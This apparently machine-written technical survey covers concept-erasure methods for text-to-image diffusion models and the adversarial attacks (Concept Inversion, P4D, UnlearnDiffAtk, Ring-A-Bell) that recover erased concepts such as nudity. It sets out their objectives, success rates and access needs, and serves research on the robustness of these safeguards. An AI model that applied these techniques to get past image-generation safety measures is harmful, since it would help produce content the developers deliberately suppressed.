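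ESD's target only points away from the erased concept and does not specify what should replace it. According to *All but One* (2023), a paper on a competing method, ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) speculates that the negative target is also a reason ESD does not remove nudity more thoroughly.

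Objects were harder to erase cleanly. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one object class erased. A classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased classes, but it also fell from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other classes. When churches were the erased class, accuracy on them fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and some pictures still showed the building without its crosses.

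### Choosing what appears instead

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues let the developer name a replacement, called the anchor concept, which is usually a broader category. For example, "cat" replaces Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, and ordinary paintings replace those in Van Gogh's style.

One method for erasing Grumpy Cat starts with 200 prompts about cats, written by ChatGPT, and 1,000 pictures that the original model generated from them. A second version of each prompt replaces "cat" with "Grumpy Cat". During training, the program adds noise to one of the cat pictures and compares the model's predictions for the two versions of the prompt. It adjusts the weights until the prediction for "photo of a Grumpy Cat" matches the one for "photo of a cat". The "cat" prediction is a fixed target at each update, so the correction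 acts only on the Grumpy Cat prompt. An extra term in the loss also trains the model on ordinary cats, because the word "cat" is part of the erased name.

In the example, if the anchor prompt predicts 0.3, the new target is 0.3 and the guided result is $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.1 = 0.95$. ESD's target led to $-4.3$, far below the unconditional prediction of 0.2. Ablating Concepts instead leads the model towards a picture it can already make.

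Kumari and colleagues tried changing three parts of the model: the text embedding, the key and value calculations in cross-attention, and the whole denoising network. When they changed only the embedding, a user could still generate the erased concept with a small spelling mistake in the prompt. Changing cross-attention made the method more robust to such mistakes but slightly degraded related concepts. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

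Kumari and colleagues also applied the method to training pictures that the model had memorised, and found that many different prompts can lead to the same picture. Even the prompts that ChatGPT wrote as harmless anchors often reproduced the memorised picture. They therefore generated more paraphrases and moved the three that most often reproduced the picture to the list of prompts to erase. For each picture, they trained against four prompts and used ten others as anchors.

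*Selective Amnesia* (2023), by Heng and Soh, treats erasure as a problem in continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new tasks without losing old ones. To make the model forget deliberately, the method divides the data into a part to forget and a part to remember, and trains the model to respond differently to the part to forget.

Selective Amnesia protects the model's other concepts with Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalises changes to a weight in proportion to how much earlier tasks depend on it. It also uses generative replay, in which the model trains on pictures it generated itself. The developer chooses what the model generates in place of the forgotten concept. According to *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026), however, the model loses some of its general performance.

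### Weakening the attention to a word

Forget-Me-Not gives the model no new picture to aim for and acts on the cross-attention itself. Each place in the latent divides its attention among the text vectors, and the attention map for a word records how much attention each place gives it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, train the network to make the maps for the concept's tokens as small as possible. If $a$ is one such map, the loss is

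$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{a} \|a\|^2$$

summed over the cross-attention layers. The program adds noise to a few reference pictures of the concept, feeds them to the model with a prompt that names the concept, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. As few as 35 updates, or about 30 seconds, can be enough.

When the concept's tokens receive less attention, the other text vectors receive more, because the attention shares at each position in the image always add up to 1. What replaces the concept therefore depends on the rest of the prompt and on what the model has learned. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues weakened the link between "James Bond" and Daniel Craig, the model generated other actors who had played the part. They also used eight nude pictures to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and tested the result with a prompt that had consistently produced nude people. One of the new pictures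 showed a group of smiling women instead of a naked man, and others showed clothed people.

The method can begin with Textual Inversion on the reference pictures. This helps when no word describes the concept well, and for some concepts it preserved poses and details better. But erasing "airplane" worked with the word's own tokens and failed with the inverted ones. Abstract concepts are difficult to suppress, and a developer may have to adjust the settings for each concept by hand.

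Zhang, Wang and colleagues considered a simpler method, deleting the concept's tokens from the vocabulary, but rejected it because Textual Inversion could find another embedding that brings the concept back. They also note that listing every prompt and synonym for a concept is almost impossible. Their own loss, however, acts only at the tokens the developer has identified.

### Calculating the new weights directly

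Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes cross-attention without gradual training. Cross-attention computes the key and value for each text vector by multiplying the vector by fixed tables of weights. If $W_0$ is one of these tables in the original model, Kim and Qi give the general aim of closed-form editing as

$$\min_{W}\;\|W c_{\text{erase}} - W_0 c_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

The new table $W$ should give the unwanted concept's vector the same output that the old table gave the replacement's vector. Kim and Qi's formula has the same form as the fine-tuning formula, but it compares keys or values instead of noise predictions. Because the multiplication is linear, finding $W$ is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and a program can calculate the best $W$ in one step.

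UCE can edit several concepts at once and takes a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same (*Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models*, 2024). Each concept $c_j$ on that list adds a term $\|W c_j - W_0 c_j\|_2^2$. According to *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, UCE's developers used ChatGPT to choose the concepts to preserve. Chen and colleagues explain that UCE can suppress nudity by mapping the word "nudity" to an empty text, so that the word has no more effect than if the user had left it out.

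A toy example shows what such an edit does to vectors that are not on either list. Suppose text vectors have only two entries and the table turns each vector into a single number, with weights $W_0 = (0.6,\ 0.4)$. The concept's vector is $(1, 0)$, its new output should be 0, and the vector $(0, 1)$ should keep its output. The least-squares solution is $W = (0,\ 0.4)$:

- The concept's output falls from 0.6 to 0.
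- The protected vector's output stays at 0.4.
- The vector $(0,\ 1.5)$, which is on neither list, gives $0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.6$ both before and after the edit. This is the output that the concept used to have.

In a real model, each table produces hundreds of numbers and there are many layers, so another vector that reproduces all the old outputs would be much harder to find and might not exist. However, the calculation does not rule one out.

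MACE, another erasure method, scales this approach to 100 concepts, according to *ACE* (2025). It combines a closed-form edit with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights for each concept and leaves the model's large weight matrices unchanged. UCE, ESD and Ablating Concepts remain standard baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), which studies repeated edits to the same model, tests against all three.

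### Training with a reward for safe pictures

ForceForget evaluates finished images, so the developer need not specify the right noise prediction at every step. Han and Li argue that unsafe concepts are hard to define precisely enough for ordinary fine-tuning, and that existing methods often remove harmless parts of a prompt too. Because the concept of nudity is closely tied to the concept of people, erasing it strongly can also make a model worse at drawing people in general.

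They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely. The model generates a picture from a prompt drawn at random from a pool of four words for nudity or sex. The program scores the picture and then adjusts the weights to favour the denoising steps that led to high scores, with a limit on the size of each update. The score has two parts:

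$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{safe}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{align}}$$

For $r_{\text{safe}}$, an image classifier scores neutral pictures positively and pornographic ones negatively. This reward alone could favor almost any picture without nudity, such as an empty landscape, so the alignment reward $r_{\text{align}}$ encourages the model to keep the rest of the content. A captioning model describes the generated picture, a simple filter deletes sexual words from the description, and CLIP measures how well the picture matches what remains. For example, "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". CLIP also compares the picture with a fixed description of a clothed person, the intended replacement.

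Han and Li found that training with the reward alone was inefficient and took many rounds, so they added a small trainable layer, the Safe Adapter, to cross-attention. It acts only on the last four text vectors of the prompt. In a short prompt, these positions contain padding, which fills the sequence to a fixed length, so the adapter can influence the picture without directly changing the vectors for the meaningful words at the front.

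Because the reward depends on the classifier, the model may learn to keep making pictures that the classifier wrongly scores as neutral. Han and Li acknowledge that their classifier detects only limited kinds of content. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) also uses rewards to erase concepts, but in flow matching models, a newer family of image generators closely related to diffusion models.

### Few training texts, many possible inputs

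The methods that change the model's weights specify new behaviour for only a small share of possible prompts. ESD uses one word to erase nudity, and ForceForget draws its training prompts from a pool of four. Ablating Concepts uses a few hundred prompts, UCE works from lists of concepts, and Forget-Me-Not targets chosen tokens. SLD is a partial exception because it acts on every prompt. At each step after the warm-up, it compares the prediction for the prompt with the prediction for the unsafe concept, but a single text still defines that concept.

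A developer couldn't list every way to combine words in a typed prompt, and free embeddings allow even more inputs because they can be any vector in a continuous space. Suppression therefore has to generalize from the training texts to inputs that training didn't cover.

Erasing a concept under one description often partly suppresses it under others. I2P prompts need not mention nudity, yet training ESD-u on one word removed 83% of the detected cases. Gandikota and colleagues also used ESD-x to erase the Eiffel Tower under five different descriptions, such as "a famous landmark of Paris". In 100 pictures prompted with the tower's name, the original model drew it 79 times and the erased models 38 times on average. Gandikota and colleagues take this as evidence that their method responds to meaning rather than merely overfitting to particular words. But the erased models still drew the tower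 almost half as often as the original did, even when the prompt used its most obvious name.

Xie and colleagues explain that concept erasure assumes a model represents different concepts at least partly separately. If nudity had its own isolated place in the model, an edit there could stop every prompt that leads to nudity without harming other pictures. The damage to ordinary objects and the churches without crosses suggest that the separation is incomplete. *CRCE* (2025) also criticises ESD for targeting only the specified concept and ignoring related ones.

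The example with $\eta = 1$ shows what an incomplete edit could mean for an adversarial prompt. For the concept's own name, the suppressed model predicts $-0.4$ and guidance gives $-4.3$. Now suppose that a different embedding $c'$ also led the original model to predict 0.8, and that the edit did not reach it. The suppressed model still predicts 0.8 for $c'$, and guidance gives

$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 4.7$$

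This is exactly the original result. If the same were true at every position and every step, the suppressed model would produce the original picture from the same seed, even though the erasure worked perfectly for the concept's name. These numbers are only an illustration. Such an embedding may not exist in a particular model, and if it does, an attacker may not be able to find it or type it as text.

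## Adversarial prompts found with access to the model's weights

Three attacks published in 2023 and 2024 use access to the weights to find such embeddings for real suppressed models. All three keep the weights fixed and use gradients to change only the input, reducing the difference between the suppressed model's noise prediction and a target. They differ in the target they use and in whether the search produces text that a person could type.

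### Concept Inversion

Concept Inversion (Pham et al., ICLR 2024) applies Textual Inversion to a model in which a concept has been suppressed. It learns an embedding for a placeholder word $c_*$ from example pictures of that concept. An embedding that lets the model accurately predict the noise added to these pictures should also let it generate similar pictures from pure noise.

The method worked without changes on the five techniques that alter the weights: ESD, Forget-Me-Not, UCE, Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia. It failed at first on negative prompts and SLD, which correct the prediction during sampling. This may be because guidance does not amplify an embedding that merely imitates the name of the suppressed concept. For example, suppose the unconditional prediction at one position is 0.2 and the concept's name gives 0.7. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 would produce $0.2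 + 7.5 \times 0.5 = 3.95$. If the concept is also the negative prompt, the result is only $0.7 + 7.5 \times (0.7 - 0.7) = 0.7$.

For negative prompts, Pham and colleagues therefore compared the two guided results instead of the raw noise:

$$\left\|\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\bigr)\bigr] - \bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + \alpha\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\bigr)\bigr]\right\|_2^2$$

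The first bracket is ordinary guidance towards the concept $c$. The second is guidance towards the placeholder, with $c$ as the negative prompt. To reach 3.95 in the example, the prediction for the placeholder must be about 1.133, because $0.7 + 7.5 \times 0.433 \approx 3.95$. It must exceed the prediction for the concept by enough to cancel the correction.

SLD is harder to handle because its momentum term makes the correction at each step depend on earlier steps, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory. Pham and colleagues calculated the correction at only some steps, which was enough to counteract the weak and medium settings and, in most cases, the strong one. The maximum setting was the hardest to counteract, but it can also change a picture's content completely.

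### What Concept Inversion recovered

Pham and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and two celebrities, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then measured how often an image classifier or a celebrity detector recognised the erased concept. The table gives the average accuracy of these detectors in percent, first with the concept's ordinary name and then with the learned embedding.

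| Method | Objects, name | Objects, embedding | Celebrities, name | Celebrities, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| SLD medium | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |

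Across the seven methods, the attack raised mean accuracy for objects from 9.89% to 57.94%. For celebrities, it raised accuracy from 8.15% to 67.13% according to the paper's text, although the values in its table average about 65.6%. The original model scored 77.9% for objects and 90.9% for celebrities, so the attack recovered about 70% of the accuracy that suppression had removed.

Pham and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that none of the seven methods withstood the attack for every concept, but their results for single objects do not support their conclusion that all seven "can be fully circumvented". With Forget-Me-Not, the learned embedding produced recognisable pictures of churches 0.0% of the time, English springers (a breed of dog) 0.0% and chain saws 0.2%, compared with 79.6%, 93.6% and 68.6% for the original model. Selective Amnesia was almost as resistant for chain saws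 (2.0%) and springers (8.2%). Both methods failed badly for other objects. The attack raised the share of recognisable pictures from 2.0% to 93.4% for parachutes with Forget-Me-Not, and from 0.2% to 87.0% for French horns with Selective Amnesia.

The zeros may also reflect damage to the models rather than robust suppression. Pham and colleagues report that in the few cases where their attack failed, the model could make poor pictures even for unrelated prompts. Forget-Me-Not's published training scripts covered only identities, so Pham and colleagues trained the object versions themselves and adjusted the training until the object was gone. This training may have damaged the models. However, their examples of such damage are paintings, so it is uncertain whether the attack failed on churches and dogs for the same reason.

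To test artists' styles, they showed fifty participants five real works by an artist and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture had the same style. Pictures from the suppressed models averaged 1.31 when the prompt used the artist's name and 3.7 when it used the learned embedding, which was higher than the original model's score.

For nudity, Pham and colleagues put the learned embedding in front of all the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts. The average count rose from 26.2 to 170.93, well above the original model's 99.75. Recovering the original model's behavior cannot alone explain the excess. The embedding came from pictures with detected nudity, so it probably also adds nudity to prompts that never led to it in the original model.

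A learned embedding might itself supply a concept that the model lacks. Pham and colleagues checked this by running Textual Inversion on four film characters. It worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales, whose pictures appear many times in a large public training set, than for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, for whom they found few or no pictures. It also worked worse for the digit 0 on a small model trained without zeros. These tests make it unlikely that the embedding alone supplied the concepts that the suppressed models drew.

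### Prompting4Debugging

Prompting4Debugging (P4D), by Chin and colleagues, takes its target from the original model. The original generates a forbidden picture from an ordinary prompt $c$, and a program adds noise to the picture's latent. Both models then predict the noise in the same noisy latent $z_t$, the original with $c$ and the suppressed model with a candidate prompt $c'$. The search adjusts $c'$ to minimise the difference:

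$$\mathcal{L} = \left\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original model's weights and $\theta$ for the suppressed model's. The general formula for concept suppression also minimises a difference between the two models' predictions, but by changing the weights, while P4D changes the text. If the predictions matched at every step, the suppressed model would remove the same noise as the original and produce the same image.

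In the earlier example, the original model predicted 0.8 for the concept's name, and the model suppressed with ESD predicted $-0.4$. This position therefore contributes $(0.8 + 0.4)^2 = 1.44$ to the error. If the suppressed model predicts 0.7 for a candidate prompt, the position contributes only $(0.8 - 0.7)^2 = 0.01$. Guidance would then give $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.5 = 3.95$, much closer to the original result of 4.7 than to the suppressed result of $-4.3$.

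Chin and colleagues tested two variants. P4D-N creates a new prompt from scratch, and P4D-K inserts new tokens into the original prompt, which makes the result easier to read. They used only nudity prompts that the suppressed model had handled safely, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of three pictures was unsafe. People checked every picture that the detector flagged. The table shows the percentage of successful prompts for both variants and for simpler approaches.

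| Approach | ESD | SLD maximum | SLD strong | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt of random tokens | 0.95 | 8.21 | 10.55 | 2.64 |
| Random tokens inserted | 14.13 | 22.94 | 23.12 | 18.24 |
| Words shuffled | 11.36 | 27.74 | 21.96 | 11.44 |
| New prompt of free embeddings | 13.32 | 25.00 | 33.33 | 20.13 |
| Free embeddings inserted | 27.68 | 33.55 | 30.39 | 21.79 |
| P4D-N | 50.65 | 25.67 | 34.03 | 25.44 |
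| P4D-K | 47.19 | 38.69 | 37.84 | 20.36 |
| P4D-N or P4D-K | 66.58 | 52.66 | 55.29 | 40.98 |

The search clearly helps against ESD, where each variant succeeded about half the time and shuffling the words succeeded only 11.36% of the time. Against SLD's maximum setting, the two variants combined succeeded 52.66% of the time, compared with 27.74% for shuffling, but the combined figure counts a success by either variant and so allows two attempts. P4D-N alone succeeded 25.67% of the time, slightly less than shuffling. Part of the attack's apparent strength against SLD therefore comes from SLD's weakness against almost any change to the wording.

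P4D-N reached 50.65% against ESD with real tokens, while the equivalent search with free embeddings reached 13.32%. The low figure must come from the search rather than from a lack of suitable embeddings. Every typed prompt corresponds to a sequence of vectors, so the free vectors include everything that text can express, and a perfect search among them could not do worse. Real tokens had no such advantage against an ESD model with cars erased, where free embeddings inserted into the prompt succeeded 41.54% of the time, slightly more than either P4D variant alone.

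The choice of model to search also matters. Chin and colleagues used Textual Inversion to learn embeddings for nudity on the original model, but only 11.91% succeeded on ESD. Pham and colleagues had found that embeddings learned on suppressed models also work on the original. Transfer from the original to a suppressed model is understandably harder, because suppression may have changed how the model responds to a learned embedding, and searching the original would not reveal this.

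A prompt found with one starting noise could depend on that noise, so Chin and colleagues tried each successful prompt with ten new seeds. On average, prompts from P4D-N produced an unsafe picture with 7.4 of the ten seeds against ESD and 9.6 against SLD's maximum setting. A suppression method's apparent successes are worth checking the same way. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) points out that a prompt that seems safe in one test may bring the concept back with another seed.

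### Information obfuscation

Chin and colleagues ran the searches in the table with SLD and the negative prompts switched on, so the program compared the original model's prediction with one that the safety guidance had already corrected. When they switched the guidance off for the search and on again for the test, the success rate rose in all six comparisons:

| Suppression | P4D-N, guidance on | P4D-N, guidance off | P4D-K, guidance on | P4D-K, guidance off |
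|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD maximum | 25.67% | 40.98% | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| SLD strong | 34.03% | 50.25% | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative prompt | 25.44% | 27.93% | 20.36% | 32.46% |

Chin and colleagues call this information obfuscation, because the guidance hides working prompts from the search. They compare it to "obfuscated gradients", a problem with image classifiers in which a defence resists attacks only because it spoils the gradients the attacks use.

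The negative prompt example shows roughly how this could happen. With guidance on, the search needs a prompt whose prediction overshoots to 1.133, and there may be few such prompts among real tokens. With guidance off, it can aim for 0.7, which is easier to reach. The resulting prompt will be less effective when guidance is turned back on, but it can still produce a forbidden picture without matching the original exactly.

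The size of the effect varies widely. On SLD's maximum setting, P4D-N gained about 15 percentage points, while P4D-K gained 0.42, or roughly one prompt. P4D-K starts from the original wording, which may already put the search near prompts that work. A low success rate with the guidance on is poor evidence that a model is safe, since an attacker may be able to turn the guidance off while searching.

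### UnlearnDiffAtk

P4D has to run the original model alongside the suppressed one. UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack Zhang and colleagues present in *To Generate or Not?*, avoids this by using the suppressed model as its own classifier. A diffusion model can classify a picture by choosing the most probable of several prompts, as an ordinary classifier does with labels. A program adds noise to the picture, has the model predict that noise with each prompt in turn, and chooses the prompt with the smallest prediction error.

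Take a target picture $x$ that shows the suppressed concept, and let $z_t$ be its latent with noise added. The average error with a prompt $c$ is

$$D(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

The smaller this error, the more probable the picture is given the prompt, roughly in proportion to $\exp(-D(c))$. Bayes' rule turns the probability of a picture given a prompt into the probability of a prompt given the picture. If all the candidate prompts $c_j$ are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the adversarial prompt $c'$ is

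$$p_\theta(c' \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-D(c'))}{\sum_j \exp(-D(c_j))} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(D(c') - D(c_j)\bigr)}$$

The attacker wants the suppressed model to treat $c'$ as the best description of the forbidden picture, so the sum in the last denominator should be as small as possible. Calculating it directly would mean choosing a set of alternative prompts and running the model on each of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with an upper bound that follows from the convexity of the exponential function:

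$$\exp\bigl(D(c') - D(c_j)\bigr) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\bigl(2D(c')\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\bigl(-2D(c_j)\bigr)$$

The second term on the right does not contain $c'$, so no change to the adversarial prompt affects it. The first term shrinks whenever $D(c')$ does. This leaves a much simpler problem:

$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

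The bound is not strictly necessary. If the alternatives stay fixed, each of their terms is $\exp(D(c'))$ times a constant, so the sum falls whenever $D(c')$ falls. Zhang and colleagues show this for a single alternative. If its error is 0.7, lowering $D(c')$ from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the probability of $c'$ from about 0.55 to 0.60.

Concept Inversion minimises the same quantity for weight-based suppression, but it learns one free vector for the whole concept from several pictures. UnlearnDiffAtk instead searches for a few real tokens to put in front of one particular prompt, guided by one target picture.

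The target picture can come from various sources. Zhang and colleagues usually generated it with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the base model for the suppressed versions. When they used version 2.1 instead, the success rate against ESD fell only from 76.05% to 73.94% for nudity and stayed at 60% for churches. They also obtained forbidden pictures with targets from the internet.

### What UnlearnDiffAtk added

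Zhang and colleagues compared UnlearnDiffAtk with P4D on 142 nudity prompts from I2P and on 50 prompts for each of several objects. These are the success rates against ESD:

| Suppressed concept | Prompt unmodified | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |

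UnlearnDiffAtk narrowly beat P4D in every row. On the nudity prompts, it had 108 successes to P4D's 99. For violence and illegal activity, the two attacks' success rates were within two percentage points of each other on all three suppression methods tested. Results varied more between concepts than between attacks. More than half of the parachute prompts worked, compared with a quarter of the garbage truck prompts.

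A control experiment in the paper's appendix provides a more serious qualification. Zhang and colleagues added random text to the nudity prompts, with as many attempts per prompt as the other attacks had search steps, and 57.75% of the prompts succeeded against ESD. Optimisation raised the rate to 76.05%, so random changes account for most of the rise from 20.42%. It seems that a person without access to the gradients could defeat ESD's suppression of nudity fairly often by trial and error. Changing only the seed had less effect, giving a nude picture in an average of 14.01% of attempts, although the other figures are percentages of prompts.

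The results for Forget-Me-Not differ from those of Pham and colleagues. Concept Inversion recovered no churches from their version, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 96% of church prompts in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The two models suppressed churches to very different degrees before any attack, which explains much of the gap. Without an attack, 52% of the church prompts worked on the model Zhang and colleagues tested, compared with 0.0% for Pham and colleagues.

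Two papers also disagree over whether using the original model helps the search. Chin and colleagues tested PEZ, an existing prompt-search technique, with essentially the same objective as UnlearnDiffAtk, which compares the suppressed model's prediction with the added noise. PEZ reached 26.59% against ESD, while P4D-N reached 50.65%, which they took as evidence that information from both models makes the search more effective. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, with UnlearnDiffAtk outperforming P4D. UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the whole original prompt and adds to it, which may account for part of the difference, and their 142 prompts include some that already worked without modification. Neither paper separates the effect of the objective from the effects of these other choices.

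Later tests with stricter criteria have found much lower success rates. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) used UnlearnDiffAtk as a baseline against five suppression methods. According to one nudity detector, the attack's success rate ranged from 22% to 70% and averaged 56.2%. When images also had to meet thresholds for quality and for matching the request, the rate fell to between 10% and 32%.

*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted only five explicit kinds of nudity. Against ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reported success rates of 0.70% without an attack, 3.51% with UnlearnDiffAtk and 5.26% with P4D. Against Ablating Concepts, both attacks lowered the rate from 10.53% to 0.00%. Tae, Zhang and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, so they had less reason to get the best results from the older ones. A search that does worse than the unmodified prompt may not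 be working as intended. But the strict count also affects the results without an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that 20.42% of the unmodified prompts succeeded, compared with 0.70% here. Many of the successes in the older papers may have been less explicit pictures.

Results were mixed on FLUX.1-dev, an image model with a newer architecture. UnlearnDiffAtk raised the strict rate from 10.18% to 23.86% against EraseAnything, a recent suppression method. Against ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk lowered the rate from 3.51% to 0.00%, while P4D raised it to 13.33%. Tae and colleagues had to adapt some methods to FLUX themselves, so these figures are less certain than those for the model on which the attacks originated. They suggest that these attacks can still work on a newer architecture.

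### Access, text and cost

The three attacks need different things from the person who runs them:

| | Concept Inversion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original model | No | Yes | No |
| Pictures of the concept | Several examples | Generated by the original model | One target, from any source |
| Result | Free embedding | Typable tokens | Typable tokens |
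| Search needed | Once per concept | Once per prompt | Once per prompt |
| Average time per prompt | Not applicable | 34.7 minutes | 26.3 minutes |

The times come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran both text attacks on the nudity, violence and illegal activity prompts with the same type of graphics card. Chin and colleagues report 20 to 30 minutes for P4D on two cards. The 142 nudity prompts take about 62 hours with the faster attack, at 26.3 minutes each, and 82 hours with P4D. Concept Inversion spreads its computing time over more prompts, because the same embedding works in front of thousands of prompts and in new scenes.

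Nobody can type the embedding that Concept Inversion learns, but the other two attacks show that real tokens are enough. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that P4D's prompts can be incoherent and can contain sensitive words connected with the forbidden subject. These weaknesses matter much more when a prompt has to pass a filter than when it only has to get around suppression in the model.

Access to the weights makes the search more efficient. In a small comparison with ten prompts per target, P4D-N succeeded on nine against ESD, compared with one for the black-box method by Maus and colleagues. The black-box search took three to five hours per prompt. Against a negative prompt, however, the black-box method succeeded on four and P4D-N on three.

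An attacker who can change the weights as well as read them has a faster option. Tae and colleagues' attack retrains the suppressed model to match the original's predictions. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it took about 2.4 minutes per concept, compared with up to 52 minutes per prompt for the prompt-based attacks they tested. It reached 35.79% against ESD by their strict count. The attack also requires the original model, and it breaks the rule that Pham and colleagues set for their attacker because it changes the model that the developers released.

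*ReLAPSe* (2026) trains a program once to write adversarial prompts, so it doesn't need a new search for each picture, although a separate search for each picture still restores individual pictures best. *TINA* (2026) works backwards from a picture to find a starting noise from which the model regenerates a suppressed concept with an empty prompt. The older attacks are still standard tests. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) uses P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk to evaluate a new suppression method, and *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses Concept Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk.

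### Who has the weights

Most people who use an image generator never see its weights, but anyone who downloads an open model has the access these attacks require. The attacks are therefore relevant outside the laboratory. Pham and colleagues point out that ESD's developers had described their method as hard to circumvent partly because it changes the weights, a claim that concerns people who have access to them.

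P4D needs the original model as well as the suppressed one. This is rarely an obstacle with open models, since the suppressed versions in these experiments all come from public releases of Stable Diffusion. Developers, for whom Chin and colleagues designed the tool, normally have both models too, but what they can do with that access is little evidence of what an outsider could do to a private model.

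Only the provider can run these searches directly on a hosted model whose weights are private. An outsider has to judge each attempt from the returned image, or find prompts on an open model and hope they transfer, as some of P4D's prompts did.

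## Adversarial prompts found without the weights, and the effect of adding a filter

A prompt found on a public model has a fair chance of working on a suppressed one because the two usually have much in common. ESD and UCE leave Stable Diffusion's text encoder unchanged, so a prompt produces the same text vectors in the suppressed model as in the original. They change only the noise-predicting network, which starts as a copy of the original network.

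If the suppression training missed the vectors of some odd string of words, that string can make both models generate the concept. A person can compose such a string without seeing the suppressed model's weights or sending it a prompt, because the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public and anyone can compute the vectors for any text on their own computer.

### Ring-A-Bell

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, built an attack that needs only a text encoder. It first turns the concept into a vector. The attacker collects pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh" and "a harbour". If $f$ is the text encoder, $p_i^{+}$ the prompt with the concept and $p_i^{-}$ the prompt without it, the concept vector is the average difference:

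$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(p_i^{+}) - f(p_i^{-})\bigr]$$

The subtraction removes what the two prompts share (here, the harbour), and the averaging evens out the peculiarities of individual pairs. The attack then adds a multiple $w$ of this vector to the text vectors of an ordinary prompt $p$. It searches for a prompt $p'$, made of real tokens, whose own vectors lie as close as possible to the sum:

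$$\min_{p'}\;\bigl\|f(p') - \bigl(f(p) + w\,d\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

For example, with two-entry vectors, two pairs might give the differences $(0.9,\ 0.2)$ and $(0.7,\ -0.2)$, which average to $(0.8,\ 0)$. For an ordinary prompt at $(0.1,\ 0.5)$ and $w = 1$, the target is $(0.9,\ 0.5)$. A genetic algorithm then searches for tokens whose vector is near the target, keeping the best candidates and repeatedly recombining and altering them. The formula has no term for grammar, so the result is often gibberish.

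According to Hsu and colleagues, this works because suppression methods separate a concept from the words most closely tied to it but leave other associations between text and concept intact. That fits how narrow the training texts are, but the attack's success doesn't prove it. A prompt could also succeed because it expresses the concept more strongly than the original did.

Neither formula contains the image model, so an attacker can prepare the prompts in advance and try the same ones on any number of targets. Hsu and colleagues therefore call the attack model-agnostic. *Erased but Exploitable* objects that the attacker must still know which text encoder the target uses, and a private service may not disclose that.

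The main test used 95 I2P prompts that often produce nudity in the original model, with one picture per prompt and a fixed seed. Only four explicit kinds of exposed body part counted as nudity. Ring-A-Bell raised the success rate against ESD from 12.63% (12 prompts) with the unmodified prompts to 35.79% (34 prompts). The increase was larger against SLD at its maximum setting, from 2.11% to 42.11%.

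For violence, Hsu and colleagues used 250 other I2P prompts and the Q16 classifier. The rate against ESD rose only from 42.4% to 54%, while QF-Attack, an older method that also relies on the text encoder alone, reached 56%. The rate also depended on which pairs defined the concept. Against ESD, it was 66% when all the pairs concerned blood and 54% when they also covered firearms and robbery. Hsu and colleagues suspect that Q16 recognises blood more easily.

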